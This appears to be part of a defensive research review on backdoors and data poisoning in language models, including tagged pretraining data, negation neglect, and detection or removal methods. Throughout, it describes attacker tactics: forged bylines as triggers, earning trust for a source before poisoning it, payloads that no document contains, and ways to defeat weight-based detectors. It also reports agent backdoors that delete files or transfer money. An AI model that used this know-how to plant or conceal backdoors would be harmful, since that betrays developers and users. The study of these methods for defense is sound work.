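Inoculation prompting is supposed to work because the prompt explains the bad behavior. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) discuss another possibility, which two of them had raised earlier. A model may tie everything it learns to whatever fixed text was present in training, whether or not that text explains anything. The model would then show less bad behavior in a test without the prompt simply because the test no longer resembles the training.

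The earlier experiments partly supported this. An irrelevant training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, often reduced how much a new behavior appeared when the prompt was absent. Using thousands of rewordings of an inoculation prompt, rather than a single version, restored wanted behavior that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but usually restored some unwanted behavior too. There were exceptions, such as a task that taught models to write in Spanish and in capitals, where irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more widely. Most results came from single training runs.

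This criticism makes inoculation prompting look less effective, but it strengthens the case that a poisoned tag would confine its payload. It may be enough that the same byline always precedes the payload, even if the byline doesn't excuse or describe it. If so, an attacker who varied the byline's form would probably get more leakage.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing the training prompt. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and take off again:

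1. Train one adapter only on the unwanted behavior.
2. Attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted behavior.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The model already shows the unwanted behavior during the second step, so training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn it. There is also no special prompt that could later act as a trigger.

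Riché and colleagues looked for triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had created them. Their test prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers in the plain version of the method. Two versions that adjusted the adapters' strength during training retained more of the wanted behavior but had some triggers, all weaker than those from inoculation prompting. An automated search for harmful prompts also found nothing new in the plain version, though the researchers call this weak evidence. These results fit the idea that fixed text in training becomes the trigger.

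### A reserved token as the boundary

A reserved token might confine a behavior to its tag better than a prompt in ordinary words, because the token appears nowhere else in the data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with a 120-billion-parameter model. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and normally outside it.

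They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control model that had the same system prompts, with the token's name spelled out in ordinary tokens, but had not trained on the documents. Together, the token and the documents prevented more than half of the leakage. The control lacked both, so the experiment does not show how much the token contributed.

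O'Brien and colleagues next described the model as an assistant in a certain mode in ordinary words, without using the token. They also measured broader misalignment, such as deception and power-seeking.

| Mode named in the test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |

The word "quarantine" alone brought risky advice back to about the level of the control model. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts had given 0% and 2%, so the words did not cause the risky advice on their own. Part of the increase may come from the shared phrasing, since the training prompts also placed the assistant in a named mode or environment. But the rates differ between the three words, so their meaning probably matters too.

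Ordinary text cannot contain a reserved token, but it can evoke the token's meaning. In this experiment, 300 million tokens of documents explained that meaning in plain English. A token that no document explains, such as one for a quality score, might have fewer substitutes in ordinary text. This is a guess, and the substitutes found for chat markers show that a token can have close equivalents even without such documents.

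The method's results also varied with model size. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work consistently at 30 billion, and at 550 billion they reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice. Adding more documents did not always help either. In a separate series of runs, leakage of risky advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion tokens.

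### What clean examples add

Most of these models were trained on little data showing where the bad behavior stops. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of marking that boundary directly in the data. In each of six setups, most training examples combined a wanted behavior with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, and only 5% were clean. Ordinary inoculation prompting puts the same prompt before every example. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead gave the clean examples a variety of other prompts and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training data.

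Leakage fell in all six setups compared with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone did not explain the drop. The model had to be trained on good behavior in the situations where the developer wanted it.

Mistakes in sorting the examples had very unequal effects. When some of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted behavior, leakage rose substantially. When clean examples ended up under the inoculation prompt, leakage hardly changed, but the prompt became a weaker trigger. Replacing up to half of the bad examples under that prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted behavior roughly in proportion:

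$$\text{behavior under the prompt}\approx 1-d$$

Here $d$ is the fraction replaced, and 1 is approximately the level without replacement. This result matches the prediction from the poisoned share, and it fits the formula better than Jia and Wu's results do. In their results, a partly reliable note lost most of its influence. The result here is an average over six fine-tuning setups and does not test bylines.

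Clean examples can also make a trigger more specific. In an extension of inoculation prompting, training examples of the unwanted behavior included both the inoculation prompt and a password, while some clean examples included wrong passwords. After training, none of 12 wrong or slightly altered passwords triggered the behavior nearly as well as the right one. The right password also had little effect without the inoculation prompt, so the behavior depended on both.

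For a forged byline, other people's articles would supply most of this contrast.

Poisoned text that loses its tag would be a problem for the attacker, because the model would learn the payload without the tag. Another site might copy the article without the byline, for instance. A cooldown also removes URL tags. If 250 poisoned pages are scattered at random through the data, about 25 of them will lose their URL tags in a cooldown that takes up the last 10% of training. Leaving 10% of tags empty throughout training, as Fan and colleagues did, would have the same effect. Both practices should make a payload tied to a URL leak, but not one tied to a byline typed in the text. None of this has been tested directly.

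### False claims that escape their warnings

Factual claims seem much harder to confine behind a tag. A model trained on documents that describe a claim as false comes to treat the claim as true, an effect called negation neglect.

The researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents about each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of several kinds. Before training, the model's answers agreed with the false claims 2.5% of the time. Training on documents that presented the claims as true raised this to 92.4%. Training on documents with several sentences of warning at the beginning and end still raised it to 88.6%. Adding warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

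The model could interpret the warnings. When the same documents appeared in the prompt instead of the training data, agreement was only 15.3%. A model can therefore use a label correctly in its prompt and still fail to learn the label's effect in training.

Four other kinds of qualification did no better in a smaller Qwen model. Agreement rose from 12.0% to above 97% with each of them, including labels that called the claims fictional or gave them a 3% chance of being true. A label that marks a source as untrustworthy may likewise do little to stop a model from absorbing what the source claims.

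Only changes to the content itself helped much. Stating what actually happened, such as who won the race, reduced agreement to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The 7% was for the claim that an invented person was a dentist. The documents repeatedly denied this, and the model had apparently linked the name with dentistry.

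A further experiment shows that a model can learn the warned documents without believing their claim, in this case that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. The researchers trained a model on the documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not support the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption and predicted the documents as well as a model that believed in it, with a loss of 1.12 in both cases. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the belief quickly returned, so training favoured the solution in which the claim leaks beyond its tag.

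In a short additional test, a paragraph describing the claim came before each document, and the model was not trained to predict that paragraph. This kept the model from believing the claim at all. One explanation is that the paragraph already made the claim predictable, leaving little to learn from the document. A byline does not describe the claim, so it would not protect the model in this way.

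Warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on examples of harmful conversations, each with a notice that models should not respond like this, it became about as misaligned as it did without the notices. The researchers did not see this in every model they tried. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that negation neglect may explain why their largest set of documents worked less well. With enough examples, the model may have learned the unsafe behavior more strongly than the statement that it belonged to one mode.

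### Earning trust for a tag

A tag can also affect how much of the tagged content the model uses elsewhere. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage trained the model on statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about each alias. Every statement began with one of two random six-letter tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. For instance, if a statement with the first tag linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

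In the second stage, the model saw only true statements about new aliases. But it answered more questions correctly about aliases that came with the reliable tag, even though the questions had no tag. So the reliable tag made the model more likely to use the content when the tag was absent, instead of confining the content to tagged prompts. The effect was small but consistent over 20 training runs.

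The researchers also tested less reliable tags. Tags that were right half of the time had no effect on the model. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the mostly reliable tag more than true statements with the mostly unreliable one, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false statements.

An attacker might exploit this by publishing accurate articles under a byline before adding false ones. The order would probably not matter, since the effect was just as strong when the researchers combined both stages. To keep a byline 95% reliable with 250 false articles, the attacker would need 4,750 accurate ones. Only 5% of the byline's articles would then be poisoned, which makes it a poor trigger. The accurate articles would help the false claims spread beyond the byline but weaken the backdoor, so the attacker would have to choose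 between these aims. Taking over a source that is already trusted would spare the attacker from publishing the accurate articles but involve the same trade-off.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to trust the reliable tag at all. On a test that asked for the person's name directly, the model did better with statements carrying a tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, in which case a new byline would start with no disadvantage. However, when they trained the model on everything at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. All the data were artificial, and nobody has shown the effect with real authors or websites.

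### Habits and claims

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in what the model learned, what else was in the data and how the researchers tested the model.

The dataset that taught the model to write insecure code also included harmless conversations in which it behaved well, so it could learn to limit the bad behavior to prompts that looked like code. Ed Sheeran's victory is a false claim rather than a behavior, and the documents with warnings were not paired with similar documents in which somebody else won. When the researchers added the real winner, agreement with the claim fell by more than half.

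Researchers also test for habits and beliefs differently. They test for a habit by asking about another subject, but they test for a belief by asking about the claim itself, so the question names the subject of the poisoned documents. Suppose Ines Tarrow's articles also assert that Corvell salt lowers blood pressure, and no other document discusses the salt's effects on health. A question about those effects then matches only poisoned documents, with or without the byline. By the formula for a tag combined with a topic, the poisoned share is 100% in both cases, so even an ideal predictor would repeat the claim. This cannot fully explain negation neglect, because an ideal predictor would also repeat the warnings.

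The next table applies this reasoning to a forged byline. All of it is inference, because no experiment has compared a habit with a claim behind the same tag.

| What the poisoned articles teach | What other documents show | Expected leakage without the byline |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending Corvell salt in recipes | Many recipes that do not mention it | Low |
| A false claim about ordinary salt | Many documents that contradict it | Low to moderate |
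| A false claim about Corvell salt | Nothing on the subject | High for anyone who asks about it |

A developer can train a model to reveal a fact only when a tag is present. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a project that linked hazardous knowledge to a special token, then trained models to answer dangerous questions when the token was present and refuse otherwise. An attacker who can only publish documents has no easy way to train the model to refuse when the byline is missing.

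An attacker who wants a backdoor that stays hidden until a tag triggers it would therefore do better to teach the model a behavior than a false claim. An attacker who only wants to spread a false claim may not need a tag, as Zhang and colleagues showed with belief manipulation.

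## Preventing and finding poisoned tags

A developer can try to keep poisoned tags out of the training data, design the model so that text cannot imitate a tag, or look for backdoors after training. The simplest measures are to allow only tags from a closed list and to audit each tag. The argument for them relies on arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested them against poisoned pretraining data.

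### Choosing and checking the tags

With a closed list, the developer decides in advance which sources get their own tag, and the labelling software marks everything else as "unknown". The software should take the source from the crawler's record of where it fetched the page, not from the page itself.

If an attacker publishes 250 poisoned recipes on a new site with its own tag, every document under that tag is poisoned. But if all small sites share an "unknown" tag, the recipes are mixed with documents from every other small site. In Gao and colleagues' corpus, domains outside the most frequent 2% supplied 34.9% of the data. At that share, a corpus of 100 million documents would have about 35 million under the "unknown" tag, and the poisoned recipes would make up 0.0007% of them. Users also have little reason to ask for text from an unknown source. Merging the small domains lowered scores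 on Gao and colleagues' tests by less than half a point.

A cutoff at the most frequent 2% of domains, which had more than about 100 documents each, would still give the attacker's 250-document site its own tag. A cutoff of 1,000 documents would exclude it, but publishing 1,000 pages on one's own site is hardly more difficult than publishing 250. It would be safer to also require that a site appeared in several earlier crawls, although an attacker could get around that by buying an expired domain with a long history.

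A closed list also doesn't remove bylines typed in the text, such as "By Ines Tarrow". The developer could delete bylines at the top of pages from unlisted sites, or keep them only on sites where the author is known to publish. That would stop a stranger from putting a columnist's name at the top of a blog post, where it is most useful to an attacker. But names also occur in running text, where deleting them would do more damage.

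Counting the documents from each source helps detect an attacker who takes over a listed source. If a site normally contributes about 40 documents to a crawl and its pages appear independently of one another, the count should vary by about 6. Real sites vary more, but 250 extra documents would still stand out. The same number would be hard to notice on Wikipedia, because in a corpus where 256,000 documents have its tag, chance alone would move the count by about 500. Counting therefore works best for small sources, where a few hundred poisoned documents do the most harm.

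Checking for added documents fails when the attacker changes existing pages. The Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues described would not add a document, and neither would the web comments that Graf and colleagues tested. To catch such changes, the developer has to compare each tag's text with its text in an earlier crawl, for example by listing the phrases that have become much more common. "Corvell salt" would be near the top of the list for a poisoned recipe site. A new product that a genuine columnist likes would be there too, so a person has to check the list.

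Attacks on one topic under a well-known name are harder to spot. The 250 forged articles about beekeeping raise the columnist's total by only 5%, from 5,000 to 5,250, but they raise the columnist's beekeeping articles from 20 to 270. A developer would see the jump only by counting each topic separately. A million domains and the 576 categories that Fan and colleagues used for their topic labels make 576 million combinations, although most would be empty. If one count in 100,000 set off an alarm by chance, checking the domains alone would produce 10 false alarms, and checking every combination would produce up to 5,760.

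### A payload that no document contains

Searching a tag's documents for the payload works only if the payload is in them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a response that appeared nowhere in the training data. Their aim was defensive, since a dataset's owner could use such a response to prove that a company had trained on it.

They chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a random answer. Training on any text pushes a model's weights in some direction, so they searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret pair. A model trained on those texts learns the pair even though it isn't in the training data.

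Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them poisoned. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the answer's tokens were among its most probable predictions. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. The largest model matched four five-token answers so well that an unpoisoned model would have about a 1 in $10^{55}$ chance of doing the same. Poisoning did not noticeably lower its scores on ordinary tests.

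A developer who searched this corpus for the trigger beside its payload would have found no matches. Searching might still have helped, because a published example of the poisoned text repeats a few words from its secret prompt. But finding no suspicious documents under a tag does not prove that the tag is safe.

A cruder check, a public quality classifier, worked much better. It rated every piece of the poisoned text, which was obvious gibberish, as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would catch the text too, but they report an average perplexity of only 8.6. That would mean a typical token had about a 12% chance of coming next, which seems far too high for gibberish, so the figure may be on a logarithmic scale.

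The method also requires much more of an attacker than publishing a web page does, because the attacker needs the model's tokenizer and enough computing power to train a similar model. However, poisoned text made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. The trigger was far longer than a byline, and its tokens were random. Nobody appears to have used the method to attach a payload to a name.

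### A control channel that text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues took the tags out of the text altogether. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives its control signals through a separate network called the encoder. They trained it as follows:

1. Split each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. Run another model on each segment separately, and record which of 844 features are present. Each feature has a short description in words.
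3. Give the encoder a selection of the features that are present and absent.
4. Train the main network to predict the segment from the preceding text and the encoder's output.

They also spliced the training text so that earlier segments were less useful for predicting later ones, which forced the model to rely more on the features. Information flows from the encoder to the main network but never back. Typing a feature's name into a prompt only adds words to the text.

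To test this, Castillo and colleagues steered several models towards a concept and had an attacker try to remove the concept from the reply by adding text to the prompt. In the first test, the attacker was a language model that saw only the replies and proposed up to eight additions for each of 50 concepts. The table shows how much of the original steering remained.

| Model | How the developer steered it | Steering that remained |
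|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Features chosen from example texts | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | Features chosen from a one-sentence description | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Instruction in the prompt, after training on steered conversations | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | List of features in the prompt, after the same kind of training | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction in the prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Instruction in the prompt | 19% |

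The separate channel has only a small advantage over the best Pythia model here, so much of the gap between Mancelle and the last two models could come from training on steered conversations. The methods differ more under stronger attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle when the features came from examples, and 21 of 47 from the best Pythia model. When the attacker could calculate the most damaging input directly from the weights, Mancelle kept 81% of its steering, while the two trained Pythia models kept 33% to 42%.

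After attacks through the prompt, the smaller Mancelle, with 400 million parameters, scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept. An ordinary model of the same size scored at most 0.83, and both were trained on the same data, so the data doesn't explain the difference. The protection covers only the prompt, and attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle's internal layers removed much of the steering.

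The design requires a lot of computation. Labelling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, even with a small dataset that the model read about ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to use each document once would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Mancelle also scored lower than the Pythia model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.0% compared with 38.6%), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the repeated data.

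A prompt could influence the control channel in one indirect way. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text it has read so far, including the prompt. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the weights.

Poisoned training data are different, because a training segment's features come from its own text. A recipe that recommends Corvell salt gets accurate features for recipes and recommendations, and the model learns that such text follows those features. If few genuine segments have the same combination of features, most of the segments that have it could be poisoned. The attacker doesn't need to write to the channel, because the labelling software writes the features there, as with the polite text that gets a "good" token.

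Mancelle also takes ordinary text as input, so a byline typed in that text could act as a trigger. The splicing might weaken such a trigger by separating the byline from later segments of its article. Castillo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo steering, but their main experiments do not include poisoned training data.

### Sampling under every tag

After training, a developer who has a list of tags can put each one in a prompt and read what the model writes. Someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have this option. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, must first sample from the model without knowing the trigger, because the model may repeat memorized pieces of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that first step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512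 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

If the payload appears in a fraction $q$ of the samples under a tag, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For small $q$, this is about $3/q$. For an ideal predictor, $q$ equals the poisoned share.

| Poisoned share | Samples per tag | For 100 tags | For 1 million domains |
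|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1,400 | 14 million |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 59 million |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299 million |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | 119,700 | 1.2 billion |

With 100 tags, the audit is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. A large company could afford to audit even a million domains. That would take 59 million samples, or 11.8 billion tokens at 200 tokens a sample, and would cost about $12,000 at $1 per million tokens.

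Judging the samples is harder than producing them. If software checks them and wrongly flags one in 1,000, the audit of 100 tags produces about six false alarms and the audit of a million domains produces 59,000. Reviewing those 59,000 at one minute each would take a person almost 1,000 hours.

The software also needs something to compare the samples with, and genuine documents from the same source in an older crawl would be better than text the model writes without a tag. A tag is supposed to change the output, so a difference from untagged text proves little by itself. For example, a recipe columnist's tag should make the model mention salt more often than it does on average. If Corvell salt appears in a third of the model's recipes under Tomas Verrick's name and in none of his older columns, the developer has a good reason to look at the newer ones.

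An audit can only cover tags the developer has listed. A list of domains doesn't include forged bylines in the body of a page, and an attacker can invent a name that nobody would think to try. The developer could collect every name that follows "By" at the top of a page, but this would miss bylines in other formats and add a very large number of names to check.

An audit of a listed tag can still miss a payload tied to one topic, such as the columnist's beekeeping, if all its prompts are about other subjects. If the model chooses the subject, the forged articles should appear in about 4.8% of samples, so about 60 samples would probably reveal them. Finding 250 forged documents from a source with 100,000 genuine ones would take about 1,200 samples. Testing a million domains on each of 576 categories, with 14 samples per combination, would take 8 billion samples and cost about $1.6 million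 at the same price. Even then, 14 samples might miss a payload about beekeeping, because a category as broad as "hobbies" covers many other subjects.

Hu and colleagues' pretrained models sometimes had a backdoor that appeared only after the models learned a chat format, so a developer should repeat the audit after post-training.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for triggers in the weights of a fine-tuned model without running it. The method requires a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the response of the early layers to that token:

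$$\sigma(k)=\text{average of }\lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in a weight matrix and $x(k)$ is the token's representation when it reaches that matrix. The average is over the matrices in one part of a layer.

This score is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with the clean models, whose scores for that token have mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$:

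$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method scores each token by its highest $z$ across the scanned layers and returns the highest-scoring token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

Khilar stopped changing the procedure before making the final set of triggers. The procedure found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models of different design. Khilar reports that an earlier method, which does run the model, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms but had to generate text in 510 different ways.

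Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One left the first 13 layers untrained, filled them with harmless-looking changes and put the backdoor in later layers, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The other added the method's formula to the training objective as a penalty. At every penalty strength, the method then failed on both backdoors tested, while the backdoors still worked 100% of the time. An attacker who can only publish documents cannot do either, because they do not control how the developer trains the model.

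Khilar's method is harder to apply to poison in pretraining data. It compares the model with a clean earlier version, but when poisoned documents are scattered through pretraining, most earlier versions will have been trained on some of them. A model trained to use metadata should also respond strongly to many legitimate tags, and the score cannot distinguish those from a poisoned one. Khilar tested only small fine-tuned models on an artificial task. The method also ignores candidates that are not made of letters, so it would miss a trigger such as a year.

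*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the Microsoft scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and mainly on fixed triggers. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a byline that activates the backdoor only for one subject.

### Signs that many backdoors share

Defenders can also look inside the model for signs that a backdoor has activated, whatever the trigger. Researchers usually rate such detectors by the probability that a prompt with the trigger gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes that reached above 99% on sleeper-agent models, even when built from examples that contained no information about the trigger.

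Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested a wider range of backdoors, including ones that made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. Their version of the simple probe averaged only 40% to 67% across six models.

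Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, worked better. The researchers gave the clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B the same prompts and looked for the features that changed most. Five features were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor, which was not used in the search, by 96%. Strengthening another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts with no trigger, so these features can cause the behavior as well as accompany it.

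A detector based on such features, trained on a single backdoor, averaged 60% to 81%, which is well above chance but too low for monitoring rare triggers. Suppose 100 of every million requests contain Ines Tarrow's byline. With a detector at 80%, about 200,000 requests without the byline would on average score higher than a given request with it.

The features were more useful for prevention. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked them during fine-tuning on poisoned data, which kept most of the backdoors from forming. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%, and that of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. General knowledge scores hardly changed. On a smaller Gemma model, though, the country backdoor's success rate only fell from 32% to 29%.

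The approach failed on an inductive backdoor modeled on an experiment by Betley and colleagues. The training data paired dates in 2027 with Israeli subjects and dates in earlier years with other countries. The model then favored Israel when an unrelated question began with a date in 2027. The five shared features did not respond strongly, and suppressing them did not reliably help. Only two features controlled the bias, and they were specific to Hebrew and Israel.

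This failure matters for metadata because the trigger was a date in front of the text. A byline trigger that relies on what the model knows about the author might cause the same failure. Mahmoud and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning or editing the weights, so their work provides no evidence about poisoned pretraining data.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

If backdoors share internal mechanisms, a developer might be able to weaken an unknown one by removing a known one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with a hidden trigger for answering harmful requests. They first trained each model to answer such requests when the prompt contained a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic". They then trained it to refuse those requests even when the dummy trigger was present. Each step used 200 examples containing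 the dummy trigger.

The table gives the success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. BEEAR, an existing defense, searches for an internal disturbance that produces harmful answers and trains the model to resist it.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Training on refusals alone | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
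| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The dummy backdoor worked best in every row. A single-word dummy also removed a trigger based on writing style, so the two triggers did not have to look alike. BEEAR came fairly close for the random string, but it lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left that score about the same in Llama and Qwen models and lowered it somewhat in Mistral.

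This defense is limited because the developer has to know what kind of behavior the attacker planted. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely helped against an unknown one that made it answer harmful requests. A developer can easily guess that an attacker wants harmful answers. But to remove the preference for Corvell salt, the developer would presumably need a dummy that promotes some other product, and would have to think of trying it. Iwahana and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning and did not test an attacker who knew about the defense.

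Among these removal studies, only *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor planted during pretraining. The researchers used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted triggers that make the models switch to French or German. They continued training on ordinary text, inserting one of the triggers in 1% of the samples and leaving the English continuation unchanged, which taught the model to ignore that trigger. After 20 steps and about 200 triggered samples, the other language trigger had also stopped working.

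They found similar effects in Llama and Qwen models, to which they had added eight backdoors by continued pretraining. Training on text without triggers for the same number of steps had no effect. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both required similar changes inside the model.

Backdoors that produced a fixed phrase were the exception. Two triggers made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and these still worked almost every time after other types of backdoor were removed. A backdoor that recommends Corvell salt looks more like this type than like one that changes the language, because it also inserts a particular string.

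Every trigger in the study consisted of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore anything of that form, which would not protect against a byline used as a trigger. Training with bylines might solve this, but it could also teach the model to ignore genuine authors, an effect no experiment has measured. This matters because a developer who wants metadata tags needs the model to respond to them.

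### When the second backdoor takes over the first

Adding a dummy backdoor can go wrong before the developer removes it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this process in agents based on Qwen3-8B. The triggers were properties of the user or setting, such as a city, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal tone. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

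They installed one backdoor, added a second with a different trigger and action, and then trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the second trigger. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In 15 experiments the first survived fully and in 10 it survived partly. In 19 it was rerouted, so that the first trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (These 44 cases are 38% of 115, which does not quite match the 56%.)

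Because of rerouting, a developer who stops halfway could make matters worse. Suppose an unknown backdoor makes an agent create a calendar entry whenever the user is in Reykjavik, and the developer's dummy backdoor makes the agent transfer money when the user is in another city. Users in Reykjavik might then trigger the transfer. A dummy backdoor should therefore have a harmless action.

Removing the second backdoor usually removed what was left of the first. The first backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when Huang and colleagues trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the malicious action. Training the agent to say nothing about the trigger seems the better choice, though the samples are small.

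When Huang and colleagues added a second backdoor with the same type of trigger as the first, such as another city or another language, the first never fully survived. This suggests that defenders could weaken a backdoor triggered by an unknown byline by adding one triggered by a dummy byline, though this may not work against a real attack. The researchers had trained their agents to announce each type of trigger with a set phrase, and they think the shared phrase explains the pattern. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase.

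An attacker can also make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, adding another erased only 36% of them, but then removing the added one brought 19 of 21 below 5%. When the developer already knew one of the original triggers, training it away cleared 52 of the 60 others, so removing one poisoned byline would not guarantee that the rest were gone.

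All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning on complete examples of the malicious action. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned agent, even though it now behaved normally. Developers can confirm that a trigger no longer works only if they know what it is. For agents, blocking dangerous actions directly, such as the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, may be more reliable because it does not depend on finding the trigger.
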